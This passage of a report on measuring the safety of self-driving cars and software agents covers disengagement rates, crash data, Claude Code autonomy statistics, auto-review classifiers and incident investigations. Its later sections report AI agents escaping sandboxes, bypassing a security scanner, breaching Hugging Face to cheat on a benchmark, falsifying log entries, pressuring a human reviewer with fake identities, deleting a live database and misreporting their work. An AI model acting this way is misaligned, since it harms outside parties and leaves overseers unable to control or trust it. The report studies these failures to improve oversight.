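Part of their objection is that the count of interventions mixes different events. Some drivers take over because the ride is uncomfortable or because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic. Sometimes neither the driver nor the car notices a danger, and luck prevents an accident. An intervention rate can't separate these needless interventions and missed failures.

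As the software improves, the disengagement rate falls because the software needs fewer interventions, but probably also because drivers become less alert and more trusting. Zhao and colleagues add that treating the rate as a measure of safety gives companies an incentive to lower the rate rather than make their cars safer.

Their remaining objection is that a long decline in disengagements doesn't guarantee that every software update was an improvement. Suppose a car's rate has fallen steadily to one disengagement every 10,000 miles, and a new update raises it to one every 1,000 miles. A forecast from the old trend will look fine until the car has driven about 1,000 miles. The only forecast that matters to passengers is for the current version, which has the least data behind it.

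Zhao and colleagues still see some uses for the data. In earlier work they fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and forecast later disengagements well, which helps a company plan its testing. They also think near misses are worth studying, provided someone first removes the spurious events and adds the missed ones.

To make a case for safety, they would combine road miles with other evidence, such as proof that a simple backup system can always bring the car to a stop. Suppose an assessor is confident to a degree *θ*, before any road test, that the car's death rate per mile is no higher than a very low target *ε*. The car then drives *n* miles without a death. How confident can the assessor be that the rate is no higher than some acceptable limit *p*? In the worst case that fits the original belief, the answer is:

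Confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

If *p* is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and *ε* is a hundredth of that, an assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about 69 million miles without a death to reach 95%. One who starts at 50% needs about 273 million, almost the same as the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated without any prior evidence. Engineering evidence can therefore replace a great deal of driving, but only if it is strong, and a major update to the system may weaken it.

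### Cruise and Waymo without drivers

Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company, both carried passengers in San Francisco without a driver, so their test records can be compared with their records on later driverless trips. Song and colleagues give crash rates for tests with a driver, and Chen and Shladover give them for driverless trips, using reports to the DMV, the California Public Utilities Commission and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

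| Driving | Period | Million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo with a test driver, California | 2015–2019 | 4.1 | 15 |
| Cruise with a test driver, California | 2015–2019 | 1.4 | 67 |
| Four companies with test drivers, San Francisco | Dec 2019–Nov 2022 | 9.2 | 15.7 |
| Waymo without a driver, San Francisco | Sept 2022–Aug 2023 | 0.99 | 14.1 |
| Cruise without a driver, San Francisco | Mar 2022–Aug 2023 | 0.73 | 60.5 |

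The last rate combines Cruise's free and paid services, with 44 crashes in 727,066 miles.

Cruise crashed about 4.5 times as often as Waymo in supervised tests and 4.3 times as often without drivers, so the crash rate in tests was a good guide to what happened later. However, this compares only two companies, and in the early years Waymo tested mainly in Santa Clara County while Cruise tested in San Francisco. The rates may also have changed in between, because the combined rate of the four companies, including Cruise, was only 15.7.

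The driverless figures are more comparable, since both companies were driving in the same city and had to report every crash, however slight. Waymo had only 14 crashes, so its true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 24 per million miles. The range for Cruise is about 44 to 81, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

Whether either company was safer than a human driver depends heavily on the human benchmark.

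| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate relative to it | Cruise's rate relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All U.S. passenger cars, 2018 | 4.4 | 3.2 times | 14 times |
| Uber drivers in San Francisco, 2020 | 15.5 | 0.9 times | 3.9 times |
| Ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, from a study that Cruise used | 64.9 | 0.2 times | 0.9 times |

Comparison with the national figure is unfair to the automated cars, because that figure includes driving on easier roads and omits minor crashes that people don't report. The figure of 64.9 comes from two overlapping studies of leased cars, and Chen and Shladover say it may count some crashes twice. Cruise used that research to claim 65% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million miles. Chen and Shladover prefer the Uber figure, but they note that Uber drivers may not report some crashes and that the driverless cars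 did more of their driving at night, when they met fewer other road users. They conclude that the samples were too small to settle whether automated cars were safer than human drivers.

Insurance claims avoid some of these difficulties, because an insurer handles a claim the same way whether a person or a computer was driving. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims for damage or injury to other people. Waymo's driverless cars had no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 property damage claims for private cars from the same areas. Chen and Shladover object that Swiss Re had to estimate how far the insured drivers drove, and that the comparison combines data from San Francisco and Phoenix, where driving conditions differ greatly. Another limitation is that Waymo took part in the study of its own cars.

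All these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier. By the autumn of 2025, Waymo had driven 61.5 million miles, which is enough to estimate its injury rate much more precisely but still well short of the mileage needed to support a claim about deaths.

Cruise's troubles became public in August 2023, days after the state allowed it to expand its paid service. Its cars blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet. On October 2, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permits after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part showing the dragging.

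Cruise's high crash rate was a warning that something was wrong, but it was little indication of harm this severe, since only two of the 44 crashes had involved an injury. A disengagement count could not have predicted the harm either, because there was no test driver to take over. The worst of the harm came during recovery, after the car had stopped, when it wrongly treated the situation as safe to leave.

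### What California counts now

The new rules took effect on April 28, 2026. Companies must now report crashes under every type of permit, in the format NHTSA uses, along with four other kinds of data.

| Data | What counts | Where it applies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Tests and commercial service with a driver | Precautionary takeovers and failures that nobody noticed |
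| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Driverless tests and commercial service | Stops that the car gets out of by itself |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second | Tests only, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more | Slower streets and commercial service |
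| Miles travelled | All miles in autonomous mode | Tests and commercial service | |

System failures are the closest replacement for disengagements. The DMV leaves out takeovers unrelated to a malfunction, which removes many needless interventions from the count. Failures that the driver missed still go uncounted. The new definition may also exclude some useful events, because nearly half of the disengagements that Song and colleagues found before crashes were precautionary. Companies still have to judge whether the car malfunctioned or the driver was just nervous.

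An immobilization is a failure to recover. The company has to report how long the car stood still before a person drove it, what was tried first, whether the car blocked emergency crews or a railway line, and whether several of its cars stopped at the same time. Until now the DMV learned of such stops from the news and social media. San Francisco's transport authority had compiled its own list from emergency calls, but suspected that the list covered only a fraction of the stops, because most of the calls came late at night, when few people were around to notice a stranded car.

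Cars that run the same software can all fail together. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped on the roads. Counting each stopped car as a separate failure would exaggerate how often problems the software can't handle occur, but averaging the failures over millions of miles would hide how badly one such problem can block a city.

Hard braking has a plausible link to crashes. Of the crashes that Song and colleagues studied, 62% were rear-end collisions, and in 40% the automated car had stopped before another vehicle hit it. NHTSA investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking and several rear-end collisions, and closed the investigation in August 2024 after Cruise issued a software fix. But braking hard for a child who runs into the road is good driving. The DMV limited the reports to faster roads partly to avoid collecting harmless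 manoeuvres, and because an unexpected stop is more dangerous at speed. Most San Francisco streets have limits of 25 mph or less, so the rule leaves out most of the streets where Cruise had its problems.

Miles travelled are the denominator for the other figures in a road record, such as crashes. Before 2026, a company could stop reporting its mileage to the DMV once it entered commercial service, which made its crash rate harder to calculate.

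The DMV expects these measures to represent safety more accurately than disengagements did. It gave companies 120 days to start reporting, so the first data could arrive in late August 2026 at the earliest. California doesn't yet have the records to test whether system failures, immobilizations or hard braking predict crashes.

California also requires an ordinary car to complete 50,000 miles with a test driver and another 50,000 without one before commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash are compatible with a rate of 60 crashes per million miles, which is roughly Cruise's rate. The requirement can therefore expose a very poor system, but it can't distinguish Cruise's system from Waymo's with any confidence.

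### Help from a distance

A car without a driver may still get human help. The DMV distinguishes remote drivers, who can steer and brake from elsewhere, from remote assistants, who give the car guidance but don't control it. An assistant might tell the car it may go around a parked lorry. Such help is the closest thing to an intervention when there is no test driver.

California's new list of required data doesn't include the number of times assistants give such advice. A stop counts as an immobilization if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, even remotely, but not if an assistant's advice gets the car out of a blocked lane. A company could therefore reduce its immobilizations by hiring more assistants, without changing its software. That would be good for traffic, but someone judging how well the cars drive without help would need to know how often the assistants stepped in.

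### What carries over to software agents

California stopped collecting disengagements before it began collecting their replacements, so nobody will be able to compare the two on the same miles. A retailer that plans to reduce supervision of its refund agent risks the same problem. Once the supervisor stops reviewing single-item refunds, the intervention count will no longer cover them. The retailer needs a second measure in place by then, and it should run both together for a while to learn how they relate.

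Immobilizations have a clear equivalent in requests that the software agent left half finished. The retailer can count these requests, measure how long each waited for an employee, and check whether a single outage stopped many at once. Hard braking has no obvious equivalent, because a software agent's sudden change of plan produces no physical signal like a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, which means the same in every car.

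Crash records are even harder to match. A collision leaves damage, and usually another driver has a reason to report it. An overpaid customer has no such reason, so the retailer has to audit payments to find its losses. Exposure is also less uniform for the retailer, because a $40 refund differs from a bulk order much more than a mile on a quiet street differs from a mile downtown.

The retailer can compare its agent with humans more directly than the car companies can, because nobody can put a human driver and a Waymo in the same place on the road at the same moment. The retailer can give the same 1,000 past requests to the agent and to its employees, then have an auditor check both sets of payments without knowing who handled which.

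## Usage records of software agents

Public usage records of software agents consist of figures that developers publish about their own products and sessions that programmers agree to share. Nearly all of these records concern coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. No regulator collects intervention reports for software agents the way California did for self-driving cars.

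### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, through which customers' own software uses Claude models. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but in the API data it sees only single tool calls and can't join them into sessions. To protect privacy, nobody inspected the underlying data by hand. Instead, Claude judged how complex each task was, whether it succeeded and why it stopped.

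The study counts Claude Code's work in turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth continued smoothly through several model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the cause.

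By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on full automatic approval. Experienced users do this more often, and they also interrupt Claude Code more often.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

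Anthropic argues that new users rarely need to interrupt Claude because they check its actions beforehand, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and that the default setting pushes beginners towards approving each step.

The figures have two further weaknesses. First, they cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such frequent users may have supervised differently from the start. Second, the amount of work in a turn varies. A user who interrupts 5% of one-minute turns steps in three times per hour of the agent's work, while one who interrupts 9% of two-minute turns steps in 2.7 times. If automatic approval goes with longer turns, the interruption rate per turn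 could rise while the rate per hour falls.

Among Anthropic's own employees, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 from August to December 2025, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the agent had improved, and the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as a sign of active supervision. Both interpretations may be right, but if a rise and a fall can each be a good sign, the count has to be interpreted alongside other evidence. At least five things could have caused the employees' 39% drop.

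| Explanation | Why interventions would fall | Effect on failures that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| Better agent | There are fewer failures to correct | Fall |
| Easier tasks | The same agent fails less often | Fall until harder work returns |
| Changed settings | The agent stops less often to ask | Rise if those stops were catching failures |
| More skilled users | Clearer instructions leave less to correct | Fall |
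| Less attention | People overlook more failures | Rise |

The success rate doubled on the most difficult class of task, which suggests that the agent improved and makes easier work a less likely explanation. The increase is weaker evidence against user inattention, because Claude judged success from the session. If nobody noticed a mistake, the session would contain no complaint, and Claude could easily count it as a success. The complacency experiments make this a realistic worry. An audit of the finished code by someone who didn't know which month it came from would help to show whether the agent's work had improved.

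### Why people interrupt, and why Claude stops

Anthropic had Claude group the reasons behind 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
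| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The last three reasons for interrupting, 19% of the total, do not necessarily involve any fault by the agent. Even the largest group includes both errors by the agent and cases where it had no way of knowing the relevant facts. The interruption rate is therefore a poor estimate of the failure rate, even when every user is paying attention.

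On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic sees this as some evidence that Claude recognises its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Usage records can't settle this, because they don't show which questions Claude should have asked. Researchers can test it by deliberately leaving out information the model needs. In such tests by Trinh and colleagues, even the best model missed more than a third of the gaps.

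Relying on a model to sort the sessions can also introduce large errors. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find moments when a developer objected to an agent's work. The model flagged 29,896, but a second pass, which checked each claim against the quoted conversation, rejected 46% of them. In some of the rejected cases, the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction, and the model had flagged behaviour based on its own negative assessment. Human experts judged 93% of a sample of the remaining cases to be genuine.

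### The 0.8% of actions that are irreversible

For the public API, Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls. About 80% appeared to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A manual check found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for oversight are probably lower. But some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

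People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. One reason is that approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds.

The 0.8% figure is reassuring about the average call, but it doesn't measure the share of tasks that include an irreversible action. If a coding agent makes 124 harmless calls in each task and then publishes its program, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every task includes one. Sampling by call also gives most weight to agents that make many calls, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sample. For the refund agent, the share of irreversible calls could reach 50%, because both the payment and the reply can become irreversible.

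### Permission prompts and automatic review

Approving actions is the most common form of supervision in these products, and developers' own figures suggest that users often approve by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when a decision seems worth reading. 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

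Most commands are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic paid for a study of whether 1,053 professional testers would notice a dangerous command. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If people at work were no more careful, by the intervention-rate formula a 3% rejection rate could come from an agent that never proposes anything dangerous or from one that does so in 22% of its requests. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage.

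Anthropic's "auto mode" replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that reviews each riskier action and blocks those it considers dangerous. It blocked 89% of the same commands and let 11% through. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions inside Anthropic, missing 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In its earlier account, Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, though the testers' results suggest that few people do.

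OpenAI reports a similar system for its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. Under manual approval, the other 720 would each have needed a person's decision. With automatic review, a second agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those seven cases and asked the user in three. The change of settings therefore cut the number of human interventions from 720 to three, although the agent doing the work was the same.

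*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the reviewer in Cursor, a programming tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. About 7% of chats that use Auto-review are interrupted at least once. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 5% to 9%, because it counts the software interrupting the user to ask for a decision, while Anthropic's counts users interrupting the agent. Gomes and McPeak also report that some business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked, but that can't be compared with the 7% either, because it is a share of actions rather than chats. If a chat contains 20 actions, one interruption per 275 or so actions is enough to affect 7% of chats.

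All of these are company claims about products the companies sell. Most measure convenience, but one comparison in Anthropic's August announcement measures harm. Anthropic had a model grade the harm from 0 to 10 in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

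This is the closest any developer has come to linking a style of supervision with damage, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, 100,000 manual sessions would include 63 with serious harm and 100,000 auto mode sessions would include 72, which reverses the ranking. The true flagging rates could equally widen the gap. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed in their work or caution.

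### Agents outside programming

Many business agents have far less freedom. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They focus on the 86 survey responses describing an agent in regular use or in a pilot. These agents worked in fields from banking to healthcare, and about half mainly served their organisation's own employees.

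Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in, and 47% said fewer than five. These limits are mostly deliberate. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the sequence of work in advance, and some only let the agent read data or propose actions. For example, one agent investigates software outages and writes reports, but engineers decide what to change.

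When the design requires a person to step in after the fifth step, that person is not rescuing the agent, and this would not be an intervention under Steinfeld and colleagues' definition. A team that counted every scheduled approval as an intervention would score a tightly controlled agent as unreliable, and could improve the score by removing a checkpoint.

Teams also rely on people to judge reliability. Of the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% have people check outputs, 52% use a language model as a judge and 42% use fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams have no standard set of test tasks and depend on user feedback, monitoring or A/B tests. Some teams have a model score its confidence in each response and send the low-scoring responses to experts. The experts also check a random sample of the high-scoring responses, which can catch mistakes that the model was confident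 about.

Feedback on harm often comes late. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learns of some errors only when they lead to financial losses or delays for patients. Upgrading to a new model can also break a working agent, and some teams keep older models running alongside new ones.

The samples are small, and the researchers recruited largely through their own professional networks. They regard the results as evidence of how teams work, not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Step limits may also have loosened since 2025. The survey is still a useful corrective to figures from coding products, where programmers can run tests and undo most changes.

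### What counts as an intervention

Public datasets of coding sessions let outsiders check some of this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had installed a tool that publishes their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7% of turns, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The intervention rate is therefore 4.5% or about 50%, depending on whether it includes objections made after the agent has stopped.

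The dataset also links each session to the code that the programmer finally saved. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, users kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% where people and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher figure may reflect less scrutiny rather than better work. They also scanned the code for known security weaknesses. Code written almost entirely by the agent introduced about 3.2 times as many weaknesses per line as jointly written code and 3.8 times as many as code that people wrote themselves.

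Users accepted more of the agent's work in the sessions where the saved code had more weaknesses. This is a strong reason not to treat a high acceptance rate as a sign of safety. It doesn't prove that acceptance caused the weaknesses, since those sessions may involve different projects and people from the others.

The kinds of failure can also change while the overall count falls. Tang and colleagues combined an earlier release of this dataset with other public logs, 20,574 sessions in total. The overall rate of objections declined over time, but two kinds of failure grew as a share of the remainder: breaking a rule that the developer had stated, and misreporting the work, for example by claiming success too early. Misreporting is a particular problem for supervisors who rely on the agent's own summary. About 90% of the episodes wasted effort or reduced trust but did no irreversible damage.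 The study counts only failures that developers complained about in the chat, so it misses any that they silently fixed or never noticed.

### What a log needs to record

An intervention count is useful evidence only if the log also covers work in which nobody intervened and can be updated when failures are discovered later. The retailer's log for its refund agent would need the following.

| Field | What the retailer records | What it prevents |
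|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Every request, with the number of actions, the working time and the amount paid | Mistaking less work for better work |
| Supervision | The approval setting, and whether anyone opened the request | Mistaking fewer checks for fewer failures |
| Version | The model, instructions and tools in use | Crediting a new agent with an old one's record |
| Source | Whether the supervisor, the agent or an automatic reviewer stopped the work | Adding together different kinds of stop |
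| Reason | Wrong amount, missing information, delay, changed request or scheduled approval | Counting routine stops as failures |
| Need | The payment the agent was about to make, and an auditor's verdict on it | Counting needless interventions as rescues |
| Severity | The money at stake, and whether anyone could recover it | Treating a $2 error like a $3,960 one |
| Later failures | Complaints and audit findings, filed under the original request number | Treating silence as success |

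When usage records omit the reasons for rejections, it is hard to tell how often the agent was at fault. Vaughan (2026) summarises research by Peralta and colleagues on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, written by agents. Of the rejected pull requests, 35.7% were failures by the agent, 31.2% failed for other reasons, such as duplicating other work, and 33.1% had no recorded reason. The agent could therefore have caused anywhere from 36% to 69% of the rejections, and later analysis cannot narrow that range if nobody wrote the reasons down.

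A written rule helps different people record reasons in the same way. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, counts a message as pushback if the person corrects the agent, interrupts it, or changes direction because of what it did. Answering the agent's question, giving it the next task, or adding a fact it couldn't have known doesn't count. Under its rule, readers judge a message by what the person wrote and what the agent had just done, not by tone alone.

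Severity is harder to judge from a conversation. Two researchers independently rated the damage in a sample of Tang and colleagues' episodes and agreed 71% of the time. The model matched their final rating only 64% of the time. The retailer can judge severity more easily because it can record an overpayment in dollars.

Some failures take time to appear, so a new agent's record can look better than it should. Suppose a retailer's complaints and audits reveal half of all wrong refunds within 30 days and the rest within 90. If the retailer compares 30-day-old refunds from a new version with refunds more than 90 days old from the previous one, the new version will seem to fail half as often even if the error rate hasn't changed. The retailer should compare refunds of the same age.

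No published dataset appears to link all of these fields to records of harm. Trębacz and colleagues list what OpenAI monitors in production, including how often actions need review, how often the reviewer refuses them and how often users overrule those refusals. These metrics show how much review interferes with work, but they don't count damage found later. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents, including deleted branches of shared code and an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal computer cluster. It describes some of these incidents but gives no rate per session.

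Among the public datasets, SWE-chat comes closest to linking user interventions with harm, since it connects interruptions, objections and saved code with a security scan. However, the weaknesses a scan finds may never cause harm, and people who volunteer to publish their sessions may not be typical. Because the projects are public and their histories continue, researchers could follow the same lines of code for a year, record which ones needed an urgent repair or caused a security breach, and test whether those lines came more often from sessions with fewer interventions.

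## Incident investigations and comparisons of tests with deployment

Usage logs describe ordinary work, but severe harm is so rare that most knowledge of it comes from a few incidents. For each incident, investigators can examine the agent's earlier intervention rate, calibration, consistency and recovery, and ask whether any of these would have given a warning. Published accounts contain few of these figures, so investigators must partly infer what each measure would have recorded.

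In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database although its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on changes. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back. Rabanser and colleagues had no test results for the agent from before the failure. The most useful test would probably have been a recovery test, in which a tester could have deleted data from a copy of a database, then checked whether the agent accurately reported the damage and what the user could still restore.

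### A persistent model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When a limited group of employees used it, it did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. In one case, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. It instead followed a public project's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to publish the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, it got around a security scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI paused access to the model.

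OpenAI doesn't give the model's scores on the earlier tests. But most of the four measures would have counted the GitHub episode in its favour:

- **Intervention rate.** An earlier model that stopped at the sandbox went back to the user, which a log could record as an intervention. The new model needed nobody.
- **Recovery.** An agent that treats a security restriction as a broken tool and finds a way past it would score well on any test that checks only whether it completed the task.
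- **Calibration.** The model could have stated high confidence that it would publish the results, and it would have been right.
- **Consistency.** Repeated runs might have exposed the behaviour, but only if the tester let each run continue for an hour and checked where the results went.

None of these measures records whether the agent had permission, but Pan and colleagues' definition of failure includes reaching the right result through an unauthorised action.

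OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

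OpenAI also states that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is a claim of predictive validity, but OpenAI gives no rates from before and after. The model, the monitor and the users' controls also changed at about the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to what the tests measured.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. The agents found ways to communicate and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation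 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

One earlier measurement did give a sign of the trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many of the agents were probably attempting tasks that couldn't be solved as intended.

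Outcome consistency would not have revealed this, because a task that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score. The list of tasks that always failed was more informative, since it could have prompted OpenAI to check which ones were impossible and what its agents did when they got stuck. The measure most likely to have given warning is a test of whether agents stop safely on tasks known to have no solution.

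In late May, an internal team had also noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff followed a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests on 7 July. The people leading the outage response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

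An intervention count for June would have looked reassuring even though people had seen the warning signs. To catch a failure, a supervisor must both notice it and act. If a team notices 80% of failures but acts on only a quarter of those, it catches 20% of all failures (*d* in the intervention-rate formula).

### What logs add to scores

Logs can show how an agent succeeded, which a score alone does not. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later used monitoring software to review the written reasoning from millions of runs, and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common during training. It also found a sharp rise in serious unauthorised communication between agents. Rewards for successful cheating had probably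 reinforced these habits while scores rose.

The logs also showed that the agents influenced each other. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent told it to. Others read the same messages and refused to take part. Formulas such as pass^k assume that runs are independent, so their results would have been wrong here even if OpenAI had perfectly measured how each agent behaved on its own.

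Investigators can interpret the same logs differently. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring software worked. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that is looking for the scoring rules.

METR's investigation also shows that logs on this scale are hard to analyse. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, so METR warns that its account may be too charitable. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove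 confidential details, although METR reports no redactions that affected its main conclusions other than those it identifies.

Agents can also falsify the evidence. METR found false entries in about 7% of the records, all of which were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors and scoring software use. Neither finding can rule out tampering that left no trace. METR considers such tampering unlikely because it would expect to have also found some visible attempts that were more ambitious than these experiments.

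### The 122 runs at AISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests advanced models. In late July 2026, it ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. The models had internet access, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

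If every run carried the same risk, that risk would be 10/122, or 8.2%, and the chance of seeing at least one such run in a test of five would be:

1 − (112/122)^5 ≈ 35%

A tester who ran the challenge five times, as the Princeton researchers did with their tasks, would have missed the behaviour about two-thirds of the time. She would need about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

However, the risk differed between the models. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives the following counts.

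| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | Chance of at least one in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 13% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Unknown |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 35% |

Even these shares are uncertain. The range for Mythos 5 is about 11% to 35% if its runs were independent, but they weren't fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The other models had 44 clean runs, which by the rule of three are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

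As in the Hugging Face case, impossible tasks played a part. Errors in the instructions led some agents to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but others overstepped even when they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it didn't think it needed to. The challenge was meant to measure skill, so its score would not have distinguished agents that stayed inside the simulated network from those that left it.

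### How long detection took

Incident records can directly supply one part of the recovery measure, the time people took to notice the problem and stop it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports the third case below, a training run in which an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot.

| Incident in 2026 | Time to detection | Time from detection to stopping |
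|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | 8 days from the first intrusion | About a day |
| AISI's runs, July | Up to 3 days | Within an hour |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours |

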